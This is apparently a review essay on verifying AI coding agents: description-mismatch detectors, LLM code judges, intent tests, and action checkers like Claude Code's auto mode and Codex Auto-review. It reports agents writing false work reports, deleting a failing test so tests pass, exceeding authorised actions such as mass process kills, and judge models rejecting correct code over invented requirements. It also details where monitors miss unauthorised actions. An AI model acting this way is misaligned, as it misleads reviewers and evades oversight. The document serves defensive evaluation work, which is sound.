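The scope score reflects whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed. The file-type score reflects whether the changed files include the kinds the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type score reflects whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. A high total means good agreement, the reverse of ARCTIC's scale. The check flags any pull request that scores below 0.61.

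Suppose a description has a sensible length (0.8) and suits the task (0.9), but mentions tests and documentation that the change barely touches (0.2). The total is 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.59, so the check flags it. With a file-type score of 0.3, the total would be 0.63 and it would pass. The weights make the check quite forgiving. If the scope and task-type scores are both perfect, the check flags a description only when the file-type score is below 0.025.

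The payment change would probably pass. Its description is short, but so is the change, and "adds automatic retries" suits a new feature. The description mentions tests, and the change modifies a test file. That modification deletes a test, but the formula doesn't distinguish deleting a test from writing one.

The check flagged 406 of the 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%. The share ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These are shares of flagged pull requests, which may differ from the shares with misleading descriptions. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the check had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548 on them. Those figures correspond to 31 flags, of which 23 were correct, and 19 misses among 42 real mismatches. They may be slightly too high, since Gong and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.61 to give the best F1 on labelled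 data, although the best cut-off barely changed when they repeated the choice on different parts of the data.

The definition of a mismatch was strict as well. For these counts, a description that was only partly accurate counted as matching.

### Types of mismatch, and what happened to the pull requests

The researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions into eight types. The most common, at 45.4%, was what they call phantom changes, where the description includes work that the code doesn't contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or unfinished text. The rest fell into five smaller types. A phantom change can keep a reviewer from noticing that requested work is missing, and an incomplete description can hide a change that nobody requested. The proportions are skewed towards what the formula can detect, because it had flagged many of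 these pull requests.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. They suggest that poor descriptions undermine reviewers' trust, but say their data can't show cause and effect.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that many of the flagged pull requests from Copilot were unfinished. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only 8 of them. The warning signs that Gong and colleagues list for reviewers include empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggest that the agent never finished. A project would reject an empty change however well the agent described it. Excluding Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged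 pull requests and 82% for the rest, a gap of 20 points. Flagged pull requests also received fewer reviews and comments than others, which would be odd if reviewers were reading them closely and losing trust in them.

### Why embedding similarity failed

Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The score is the similarity between the description's list and the code's list. This method is popular because it takes little computation and needs no hand-written rules.

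The embedding score flagged 60% of all the pull requests. On the 600 labelled ones, it found 33 of the 42 real mismatches but raised about 400 flags, for a precision of 0.083. Picking 400 of them at random would have given a precision of about 0.07, since 7% of the labelled pull requests were real mismatches, so the score was almost useless. Requiring both the formula and the embedding score to flag a pull request raised precision only from 0.742, for the formula alone, to 0.760 and cut recall from 0.548 to 0.452.

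Gong and colleagues don't explain the failure in detail, but the way embeddings work suggests two reasons. First, a good description is often much more abstract than the code, so the two can look dissimilar even when the description is accurate. For example, "Stop the app from freezing" may share little with forty lines of network code. Second, a false description is usually about the same subject as the code. "Retries up to three times" and "retries without limit" would both be close to the payment client's code, although only one is true. The model was also small, at 0.6 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

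*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) got nearly the opposite result with similarity scores. It found consistently high semantic similarity between agents' descriptions and their code, and concluded that the descriptions are generally coherent with the edits. Both results fit the view that these scores mainly reflect subject matter. If so, whether the scores look high or low depends largely on the measure and the cut-off, and a high score is weak evidence that a description is true.

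### Having a model read both texts

A language model can read the description and the code together and look for contradictions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, tested six open models on 52,127 code changes, each with a short message describing it. Another model had altered some of the messages to make them false. On average, the six caught about 64% of the false messages and wrongly rejected about 14% of the true ones. (The abstract attaches these figures to the opposite kinds of message, but the paper's own results for each type of falsehood support this reading.)

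False statements about a change's purpose were among the hardest to catch. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 77% of the messages that named the wrong component but only 50% of those that gave the wrong reason for the change. In one case, a developer had removed a debugging line because it could cause a fault, and the altered message gave the reason as "improved monitoring". The tested model accepted this because the line was gone and nothing in the code showed why. These were mid-2025 models, and newer ones would surely do better overall. But even a stronger model can't find the reason for a change in code that doesn't show it, so ARCTIC looks for the reason in the conversation.

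A model can also check an agent's account against the record of its session, including the commands it ran and their output. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, did this for reports that agents gave developers about their work. Of 435 reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. This figure is not directly comparable with the much lower 1.7% that Gong and colleagues' formula flagged, because the formula measures how poorly a whole description fits its code, rather than counting every description with an unsupported claim.

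The researchers then built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. On individual claims, it had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 87.0%. The same model without the list, asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 59.7%. In one report, an agent had described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more items. The detector flagged this error, but the simpler version missed it. The gain suggests that a team should give its checker a list of the kinds of mismatch to look for, including the two from the payment client: a limit that the code doesn't enforce, and tests that pass because the agent deleted the one that failed.

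### An accurate description of the wrong change

ARCTIC checks the code against the author's intent, whereas Gong and colleagues' formula checks it against its description. An agent that misunderstands a request may still describe its work accurately. Suppose the author wants retries for charges, but the agent adds them to the refund software, with a limit of three, and writes "adds up to three retries to refunds". The change should pass a description check, because the sentence is true, but fail an intent check.

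If the agent changes the payment client exactly as requested but incorrectly writes that it also updated the manual, the code still passes an intent check. Someone should correct the description, since later developers may rely on it, but the code can stay as it is.

| Result | Accurate description | Inaccurate description |
|---|---|---|
| Code matches the intent | Passes both checks | Fails only the description check |
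| Code diverges from the intent | Fails only the intent check | Fails both checks |

A team that runs only a description check will miss every divergence that the agent reports honestly. As agents get better at describing their work, more of the remaining divergences will probably be of this kind.

If most of the inferred intent comes from the agent's own summary, an intent check can also end up, unnoticed, only testing whether the code matches that summary. In the refund case, the inferred intent could then be "add retries to refunds", and the code would match it perfectly. A low drift score is therefore less trustworthy when the author said little. A team could guard against this by showing which parts of the inferred intent come from the author's own words.

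## Asking a model or a test whether the code does what was asked

The most direct check is to show a model the request and the code and ask whether the code satisfies it. This skips the separate description that back-translation needs. A team can also run the code and watch what it does, if someone has written the expected behaviour in a form a computer can check.

### A yes-or-no question

Jin and Chen tested the direct method on more than 700 short Python tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task has a written requirement, a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged every program against its requirement, without running the code, under three prompts. The first prompt required only a yes or no. The second also required a short explanation, and the third required the model to explain any rejection and supply corrected code.

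The longer prompts made GPT-4o reject far more correct code. These are its false alarms:

| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 26.2% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| With an explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% | 45.0% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 87.9% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o also accepted less faulty code, but it had accepted little to begin with. On HumanEval's 164 pairs of programs, the longest prompt reduced the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted from 4 to 0 and raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. Other models reacted less strongly. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from rejecting 25.6% of correct programs to 34.1% on the same benchmark, and Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct programs when the prompt asked for an explanation alone.

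Jin and Chen sorted the models' 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14.1% claimed the code broke a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% claimed a boundary error, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the requirement. Few explanations cited style or speed.

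Suppose the payment client correctly gives up after three attempts, but a model rejects the code because it doesn't wait longer before each new attempt. Waiting longer may be good engineering, but the author didn't ask for it, so the rejection is a false alarm.

### Newer models and better labels

All five models are old by late 2026. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models, mostly smaller ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the same programs and prompts. Farrag also checked the benchmarks and found that many of the supposedly correct programs were faulty.

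| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Yes or no only | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels corrected further | 3.7% | 5.9% |

For the third row, Farrag dropped programs whose labels failed a check against stronger tests and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. Farrag then searched for inputs that would break the remaining "correct" programs and found 79 faulty ones, which the last row leaves out. The figures in that row may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that the models had rejected. Still, in many of the apparent false alarms, the models had correctly flagged faults that the benchmarks' makers had missed.

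The longest prompt increased rejections by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 in every row, so the effect Jin and Chen found is real, but it matters much less when the starting rate is low. Misses hardly changed (1.0% with the short prompt and 0.8% with the long one). The long prompt does help the reviewer. When a model rightly rejected a faulty program, its explanation identified the fault 99.5% of the time, as judged by another model, and its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

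At the corrected rates, if 50 of every 1,000 changes diverge, the short prompt would raise about 35 false alarms and the long one about 56. Either would correctly flag about 50 changes. The 21 extra false alarms seem acceptable if a person will read the explanation. If software acts on the verdict alone, the short prompt is better, as Farrag also concludes.

Stronger models were less strict. With the long prompt and audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Permission to run code didn't clearly help. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, judge the HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version, which didn't test the fault it had reported.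 A team that uses an agent this way should require it to run the original code on the input it says causes the failure.

These programs are short functions with clear written requirements, so the rates could be quite different for a change across twenty files. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a wider range of rates in hardware design. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. The reasons for rejection again included invented requirements, such as ones about timing and how a circuit resets.

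Mahmud's results also suggest that benchmarks may understate how often models miss real bugs. On 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 chances to catch a real bug written by another model, but only 9 of 504 chances to catch a bug planted by changing a single operator. Most of the faulty programs in Farrag's study also contained planted bugs. A planted bug usually sits in otherwise sensible code, whereas a model that misunderstands a task may write a whole program that looks right.

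### Getting the reasoning before the verdict

Jin and Chen prompt models to give the verdict first and the explanation second. Mahmud tested whether the order matters, using three of the weaker models. Putting the explanation before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Telling the model to trace the logic step by step didn't help when the verdict still came first, but combining step-by-step tracing with the explanation-first order raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points. In one verdict-first response, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then explained that it was buggy. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

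So explanations aren't harmful in themselves. An explanation written after the verdict can't change it, while the request for a fix may push the model towards finding something to fix. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) had already tested a prompt that had the model summarise the requirement, describe the code separately and then compare the two. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%, but Gemini's rate on MBPP rose from 33.5% to 37.5%. The study used only correct programs, so it can't show whether the new prompt let more faulty code through.

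### Testing the model's suggested fix

Jin and Chen's main remedy is to treat the suggested fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected one, their filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs generated by a model. There are four possible outcomes:

| Original program | Suggested fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Changes the verdict to yes |
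| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to yes |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Asks the model again, up to twice |

The average false alarm rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Miss rates rose slightly in most cases. GPT-4o's miss rate on HumanEval, for example, went from zero to 1.8%.

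Farrag found that the released code behind the MBPP result defined the tests but never ran them, so any program that loaded counted as passing. With working tests and current models, the filter cut false alarms on the Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised misses from 0.8% to 1.2%. The gain was smaller partly because many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 82 of them, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on some generated input, and in 57 of those the requirement supported the fix.

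In Farrag's results, the few examples printed in the requirement worked as well as the hidden tests, and 39 of the filter's 62 corrections came from finding that the fix behaved like the original, which requires no knowledge of the right output. These results partly address the objection that a team with tests good enough to overrule the model could run those tests and not ask the model at all.

However, comparing behaviour can miss a real defect. Suppose a model rejects the payment client and adds the missing limit. The two versions behave differently only in a long outage, so if the generated inputs contain only brief network failures, both versions will pass and behave the same, and the filter will overturn a correct rejection. It would be safer to leave the flag in place and show the reviewer that the tests found no difference.

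### Tests as statements of intent

A test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. A postcondition is a statement that must be true when a function finishes, whatever the input. Either can record part of the author's intent in a form a computer can check without a model's judgement.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the author might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A test with the expected answer settles this for one list. For the second meaning, a postcondition could require every number in the result to appear exactly once in the original list. An empty result would satisfy that, so a second postcondition has to require every number that appears exactly once in the original to be in the result.

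A postcondition can be true of correct code and still be too weak to catch a fault. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) therefore measures both whether the correct program satisfies the postconditions and whether they catch each of a set of deliberately broken versions. A team can do the same with its own tests by breaking the code in the way it fears most and checking that a test fails.

For the payment client, this Python test would catch the missing limit:

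```python
def test_gives_up_after_three_attempts():
    network = FakeNetwork(drop_first=10)
    client = PaymentClient(network)
    with pytest.raises(PaymentFailed):
        client.charge(order="A17", amount=20)
    assert network.requests_sent == 3
```

The test uses a fake network, so no real card is involved. The network drops the first ten requests and then starts working. A client with the right limit sends three requests and reports that the payment failed. The agent's client keeps trying until the eleventh request succeeds, so it never reports a failure and the test fails. A weaker test, in which the network drops only the first request, would pass with or without the limit.

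Writing the test also exposes an ambiguity. "Give up after three attempts" could mean three requests in total, or the original request and three more. The scope statement suggested earlier, "resend a failed charge at most three times", has the second meaning, which would make the correct total 4 requests. A developer could easily overlook the difference in prose, but has to choose a number to write the last line of the test.

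No test of this kind would catch the deleted test. Tests check what the program does when it runs, and deleting a test doesn't change that. The yes-or-no question wouldn't catch it either, because the deletion breaks no requirement about payments. A team can find the deletion by comparing the lists of tests from before and after the change, or expose what it hid by running the old tests on the new code. The team should also store the tests the author has confirmed in a place the agent can't edit.

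### Whether authors can confirm a test

A model can draft the tests, but as Lahiri notes, only the user can confirm that they express what the user meant. People aren't always good at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written postconditions and asked whether each one was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing. They were equally confident about both kinds, at about 4 out of 5.

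The hardest example involved a function that returns the elements shared by two lists, without repeats. The incorrect postcondition failed if the first list contained a shared element twice. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Plain-language explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of the postcondition, people felt more confident but were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without an explanation.

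Concrete examples may be easier to judge than general rules. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they differ and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For a function that returns the elements two lists share, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder and 40% without it. This study was small and set different tasks from the earlier one, so the two don't prove that examples are better, but an author can check "three requests, then failure" much faster than a line of logic.

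A third option is for the author to confirm a decision in plain language and have a model write the test. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a tool that asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, such as whether a paper's authors should be able to see who reviewed it. It turns each answer into a set of tests and runs them while an agent writes the code. Fourteen programmers each completed one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, then described from memory the rules they thought their software followed. The code contradicted 4.7% of these rules when they had used Aporia and 12.1% when they had used Claude Code.

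The tests may account for only part of the benefit. Aporia users also made about three times as many design decisions, and 11 of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests. They confirmed the decisions and trusted the model to translate them into tests. If it translated one wrongly, the code could pass a test that the author never really approved. The method also covers only decisions that a test can check, which excludes instructions like "Do not edit code that belongs to other teams" because they concern the change itself and not how the program runs.

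### When several programs disagree

When an agent has only one turn to answer, it usually silently assumes one meaning of an ambiguous request, according to *ClarEval* (2026). A single program therefore gives no sign that the request was unclear. A checker may be able to detect the ambiguity without asking the author anything, by comparing several programs written for the same request, as some of the question-asking methods described earlier do.

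Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what disagreement proves. If a task has one correct output for each input and two programs give different outputs, at least one of them must be wrong. It follows that:

chance that two programs disagree ≤ 2 × chance that one program is wrong

Suppose that during an outage, six of ten programs for the payment client send three requests and the other four send four requests. Two programs drawn at random, with replacement, will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. At least one program is wrong whenever two disagree, so at least half that figure, or 24% of the programs, must be wrong. The true share is 40% if the author meant three requests and 60% if the author meant four.

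Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two of the benchmarks that Jin and Chen used, normally with ten programs per task. Disagreement between the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, without false alarms. That there were no false alarms depends on assuming that only one output is correct. If the author doesn't care whether the client waits one second or two between attempts, programs that differ on this can all be acceptable. Disagreement then shows that the request left a choice open, which may or may not be worth asking the author about.

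Many requests leave such choices open. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, took 1,304 programming tasks and made each one ambiguous in four ways. Models given the same wording often wrote programs that behaved differently. When asked directly whether a requirement was ambiguous, they caught most of the ambiguous ones but also flagged too many clear ones, and they were poor at locating the ambiguity. Running several programs instead produces a specific input on which they differ, which a reviewer can show to the author.

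The method also works on requirements before anyone writes code. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a model translate each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times, and used a solver to find situations in which the translations disagreed. The five translations of each requirement produced 1.59 distinct versions on average. One pair of requirements set different alarm thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. After the procedure clarified the wording, the model's five translations of every requirement agreed, but the agreed meaning could still differ from what the engineers intended.

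Disagreement between programs can't reveal a mistake they all share. That is why Valentin and colleagues missed about a third of the tasks with errors, and generating fifty programs per task instead of ten raised the detection rate by only 8 percentage points. One ambiguous request in Yang and colleagues' benchmark is for "the product of the digits" of a number, but the original task was to multiply only the odd digits. Nothing in the wording hints at this, so every program might well multiply all the digits.

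Asking the same model repeatedly has the same limit. Mahmud had three models judge each circuit five times, and 93–94% of circuits received five identical answers. Taking the majority verdict never improved accuracy. Checking the code with a different model helps only if the two models don't make the same mistake.

The payment client could have a fault that none of these methods reliably finds. If the network drops after the payment company has received a charge but before it replies, resending the charge may bill the customer twice. The developer didn't mention this, so the test above doesn't cover it, and ten generated programs might all resend without checking. A model answering the yes-or-no question might object, but its objection would be an invented requirement by the standard of the over-rejection studies. The author would surely still want to know, so a checker could list objections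 with no basis in the request separately, as questions for the author, and not count them as evidence that the code diverges.

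## Checking an agent's action before it runs

A check on finished code comes too late to prevent an action that can't be undone. The agent in the payment example might mistake a table of past orders for test data and delete it. A reviewer may not even find out, because a pull request lists only edits to code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A checker flagged the commands before they ran. A reviewer who found them in a log the next day would have been too late to prevent the shutdown and could only have restarted the jobs.

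That checker is part of auto mode, a Claude Code setting that Anthropic released in March 2026 and began making the default in August. Without it, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic argues that people who see so many stop paying close attention. The acceptance rate doesn't prove this, since most commands are harmless, but a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that people approve dangerous commands too readily.

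### What runs without a check

Auto mode lets most actions run without sending them to the checker. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files in the project folder because the developer can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. Users can allow particular commands in advance, such as the one that runs the tests, but auto mode suspends any rule it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The checker examines nearly everything else, including other shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and launching more agents.

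This keeps routine coding fast, but it means auto mode does not check the code itself. If the agent in the payment example deleted the test by editing the test file, auto mode would normally treat the edit as routine work, and someone would have to notice the deletion at review.

### A fast stage and a slower one

The checker is a language model, separate from the agent, that judges an action in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs at once. Otherwise, the same model gets the same text with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Only a block at this second stage stops the action.

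Most actions pass the first stage, so the system rarely has to spend time on reasoning. The second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can correct a false alarm or wrongly release an action that was rightly flagged, but it can't catch anything that the first stage allowed.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally keeps working without waiting for a person. It gets the reason for the block instead of the command's output, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The user sees a notification and can approve the action for a retry. Auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

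This limits the disruption from false alarms, because most of them make the agent retry once and don't affect the user. But people see little of what the checker catches. If the checker stops an agent from deleting a colleague's files and the agent moves on, the user may never ask why it tried.

Anthropic has changed how Claude Code handles these limits in unattended runs. In March, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached either limit. According to *Permission modes*, part of the product's current documentation, the agent now carries on, though the blocked action still doesn't run. The limits therefore no longer lead to human review in those runs. In an interactive session, a team can write a rule so that a person sees, for example, every attempt to push code. Claude Code applies such rules before it consults the checker, and they prompt the user even in auto mode.

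### Commands without explanations

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence the verdict. For example, if the agent mistakenly writes "these branches are all mine" and then deletes them, a checker that reads the sentence may repeat the mistake.

Anthropic also removes the output of earlier commands, mainly for security. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

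Anthropic tried two alternatives. Giving the checker the agent's messages and the command output made it worse at catching actions that went too far, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to sway the checker. When given only the commands, the checker missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly requested, because it couldn't see the messages in which they had asked for them.

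Anthropic added command output and the agent's messages together, so the first result doesn't show that command output is harmful. Yang and colleagues later found that output helps when the request states its scope. Anthropic has since given the checker some context that doesn't come from the agent, including the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the checker also receives a report on whether there is any.

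### Serving a goal and being authorised

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the remote server, selects some by matching their names and issues a command to delete them. This serves the user's goal, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the request doesn't say which branches count as old. Anthropic designed auto mode to block the deletion because the request is vague and the action is destructive and irreversible.

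The principle is that the user authorises only what they ask for, so anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the user has authorised a cancellation, but perhaps not of that job. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise anything.

The current documentation applies the same principle to force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises it, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. "You can force-push" isn't enough either, because the user has to name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and a few prohibitions hold whatever the user says.

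This is stricter than most people are with a colleague. Someone told to clean up old branches might delete the obviously abandoned ones without checking first, and the person who gave the instruction might be pleased. Blocking the agent in that case is a false alarm. The strict reading is still reasonable when a mistake would be hard to reverse, and auto mode mostly applies it to such actions.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the checker should block pushes that it would otherwise allow, until the user lifts the limit. But the checker rereads the conversation each time and keeps no separate list of limits, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code compresses a long session. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a written rule that denies the action.

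### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses (52 overeager actions) | 6.6% | 17% |

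The second stage therefore removed about 810 of 850 false alarms, but it also let through some actions that the first stage had rightly caught. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 false alarms. It could reach three false alarms in a row much sooner, since an agent that has just been blocked may well try something similar.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it comes from so few cases. A rate of 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval:

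interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. So the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

The interval covers only chance variation, and there are two reasons to think the real rate is higher. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. It also tuned the first stage on these cases, and a checker usually does somewhat worse on cases it wasn't tuned on.

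In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but mistook something in the conversation for permission. One user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention force-pushing. In other sessions, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions to correct this, but every version it tried made the checker worse overall.

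This may also explain why misses rise at the second stage. A model that must reason about whether the user agreed has more chances to find something that resembles agreement. If so, a team would gain more from clearer statements of permission than from a longer list of dangerous commands.

Anthropic says 17% is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all permission requests, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully. For high-stakes changes to live systems, it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

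### A stress test with unclear limits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on a benchmark they call AmPermBench. Yang and colleagues later took their 128 operations tasks from it. In these tasks, permitted and forbidden objects often have similar names. For example, when a user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must leave job-dev-4812-s alone.

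The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | All actions | Actions the checker examined |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 142 | 91 |
| Unauthorised actions allowed | 115 (81.0%) | 64 (70.3%) |
| Authorised actions | 111 | 69 |
| Authorised actions blocked | 22 (19.8%) | 22 (31.9%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the 81.0% is 73.8–87.4%. Auto mode allows some kinds of action without a check. These made up 36.8% of all the actions and included 51 of the 142 unauthorised ones, so even a perfect checker would have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions.

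The results for the actions the checker examined are more worrying. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Auto mode was stricter on tasks that affected high-impact systems, where it missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions and blocked 34.8% of authorised ones, compared with 88.1% and 9.2% on low-impact tasks. That fits Anthropic's diagnosis that the checker detects risk better than consent.

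Auto mode made little difference on these tasks. The agent safely completed 29.7% of them with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services.

A model judged whether each action was authorised, which could have introduced errors. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing all six disputed labels would lower the 81.0% only to 79.6%.

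### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two miss rates were measured on different kinds of work. Anthropic's 52 cases arose in ordinary sessions, and in each one somebody could see that the agent had gone too far. AmPermBench is a stress test that surrounds the right target with wrong ones and often leaves the limits unstated, so many of its misses probably stem from a lack of information as well as poor judgement. The 81% also counts actions that the checker never examined, so 70.3% is the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's.

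The miss rate a team should expect in its own work depends on how its authors write requests, so neither rate predicts it. Suppose the checker misses 17% of conspicuous overreach and 70% of the cases where a forbidden object closely resembles a permitted one. The overall miss rate is about 22% if one unauthorised action in ten is of the harder kind, and about 44% if half are. A team whose developers often make loose requests about shared systems should expect a rate closer to 44%.

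### Whether a sandbox would be better

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, responded to the launch in *Auto mode for Claude Code* by arguing that protections based on AI are "non-deterministic by nature". Willison prefers a sandbox, which uses fixed rules to limit the files and network addresses a program can reach. The post is mainly about malicious instructions, but the argument also applies to honest mistakes. A model's verdict on the same command can change from one run to the next, as Yang and colleagues saw when they repeated their tests, while a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

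Anthropic largely concedes the point. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended running auto mode in isolated environments. Two months later, *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledged that any probabilistic defence misses some cases and that protection by models "can't stand alone". Anthropic's case for auto mode is that limits on the environment aren't always available. Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Where a sandbox does fit the work, it also reduces interruptions. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

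The disagreement had narrowed by August. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but still wanted to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Willison seems right that the fixed limits should come first. An agent with no access to the live payment service can't charge a real card, however badly it misreads the request. But a sandbox can't determine whether an agent is using the access it needs as the author intended. An agent deleting old branches from a server needs permission to delete branches there, and the sandbox can't distinguish the branches the author meant from the others. A sensible division is to use the sandbox to block everything the task never requires, and the checker to judge what remains.

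### How Codex combines the two

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how the company checks the actions of its agent Codex. Codex can do anything inside a sandbox without a check. When it needs to go further, for example to use the network or edit a file outside the sandbox, it submits a request, and a second agent approves or denies it.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
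| Runs without a check | Reading, edits in the project folder, commands the user has allowed | Anything the sandbox permits |
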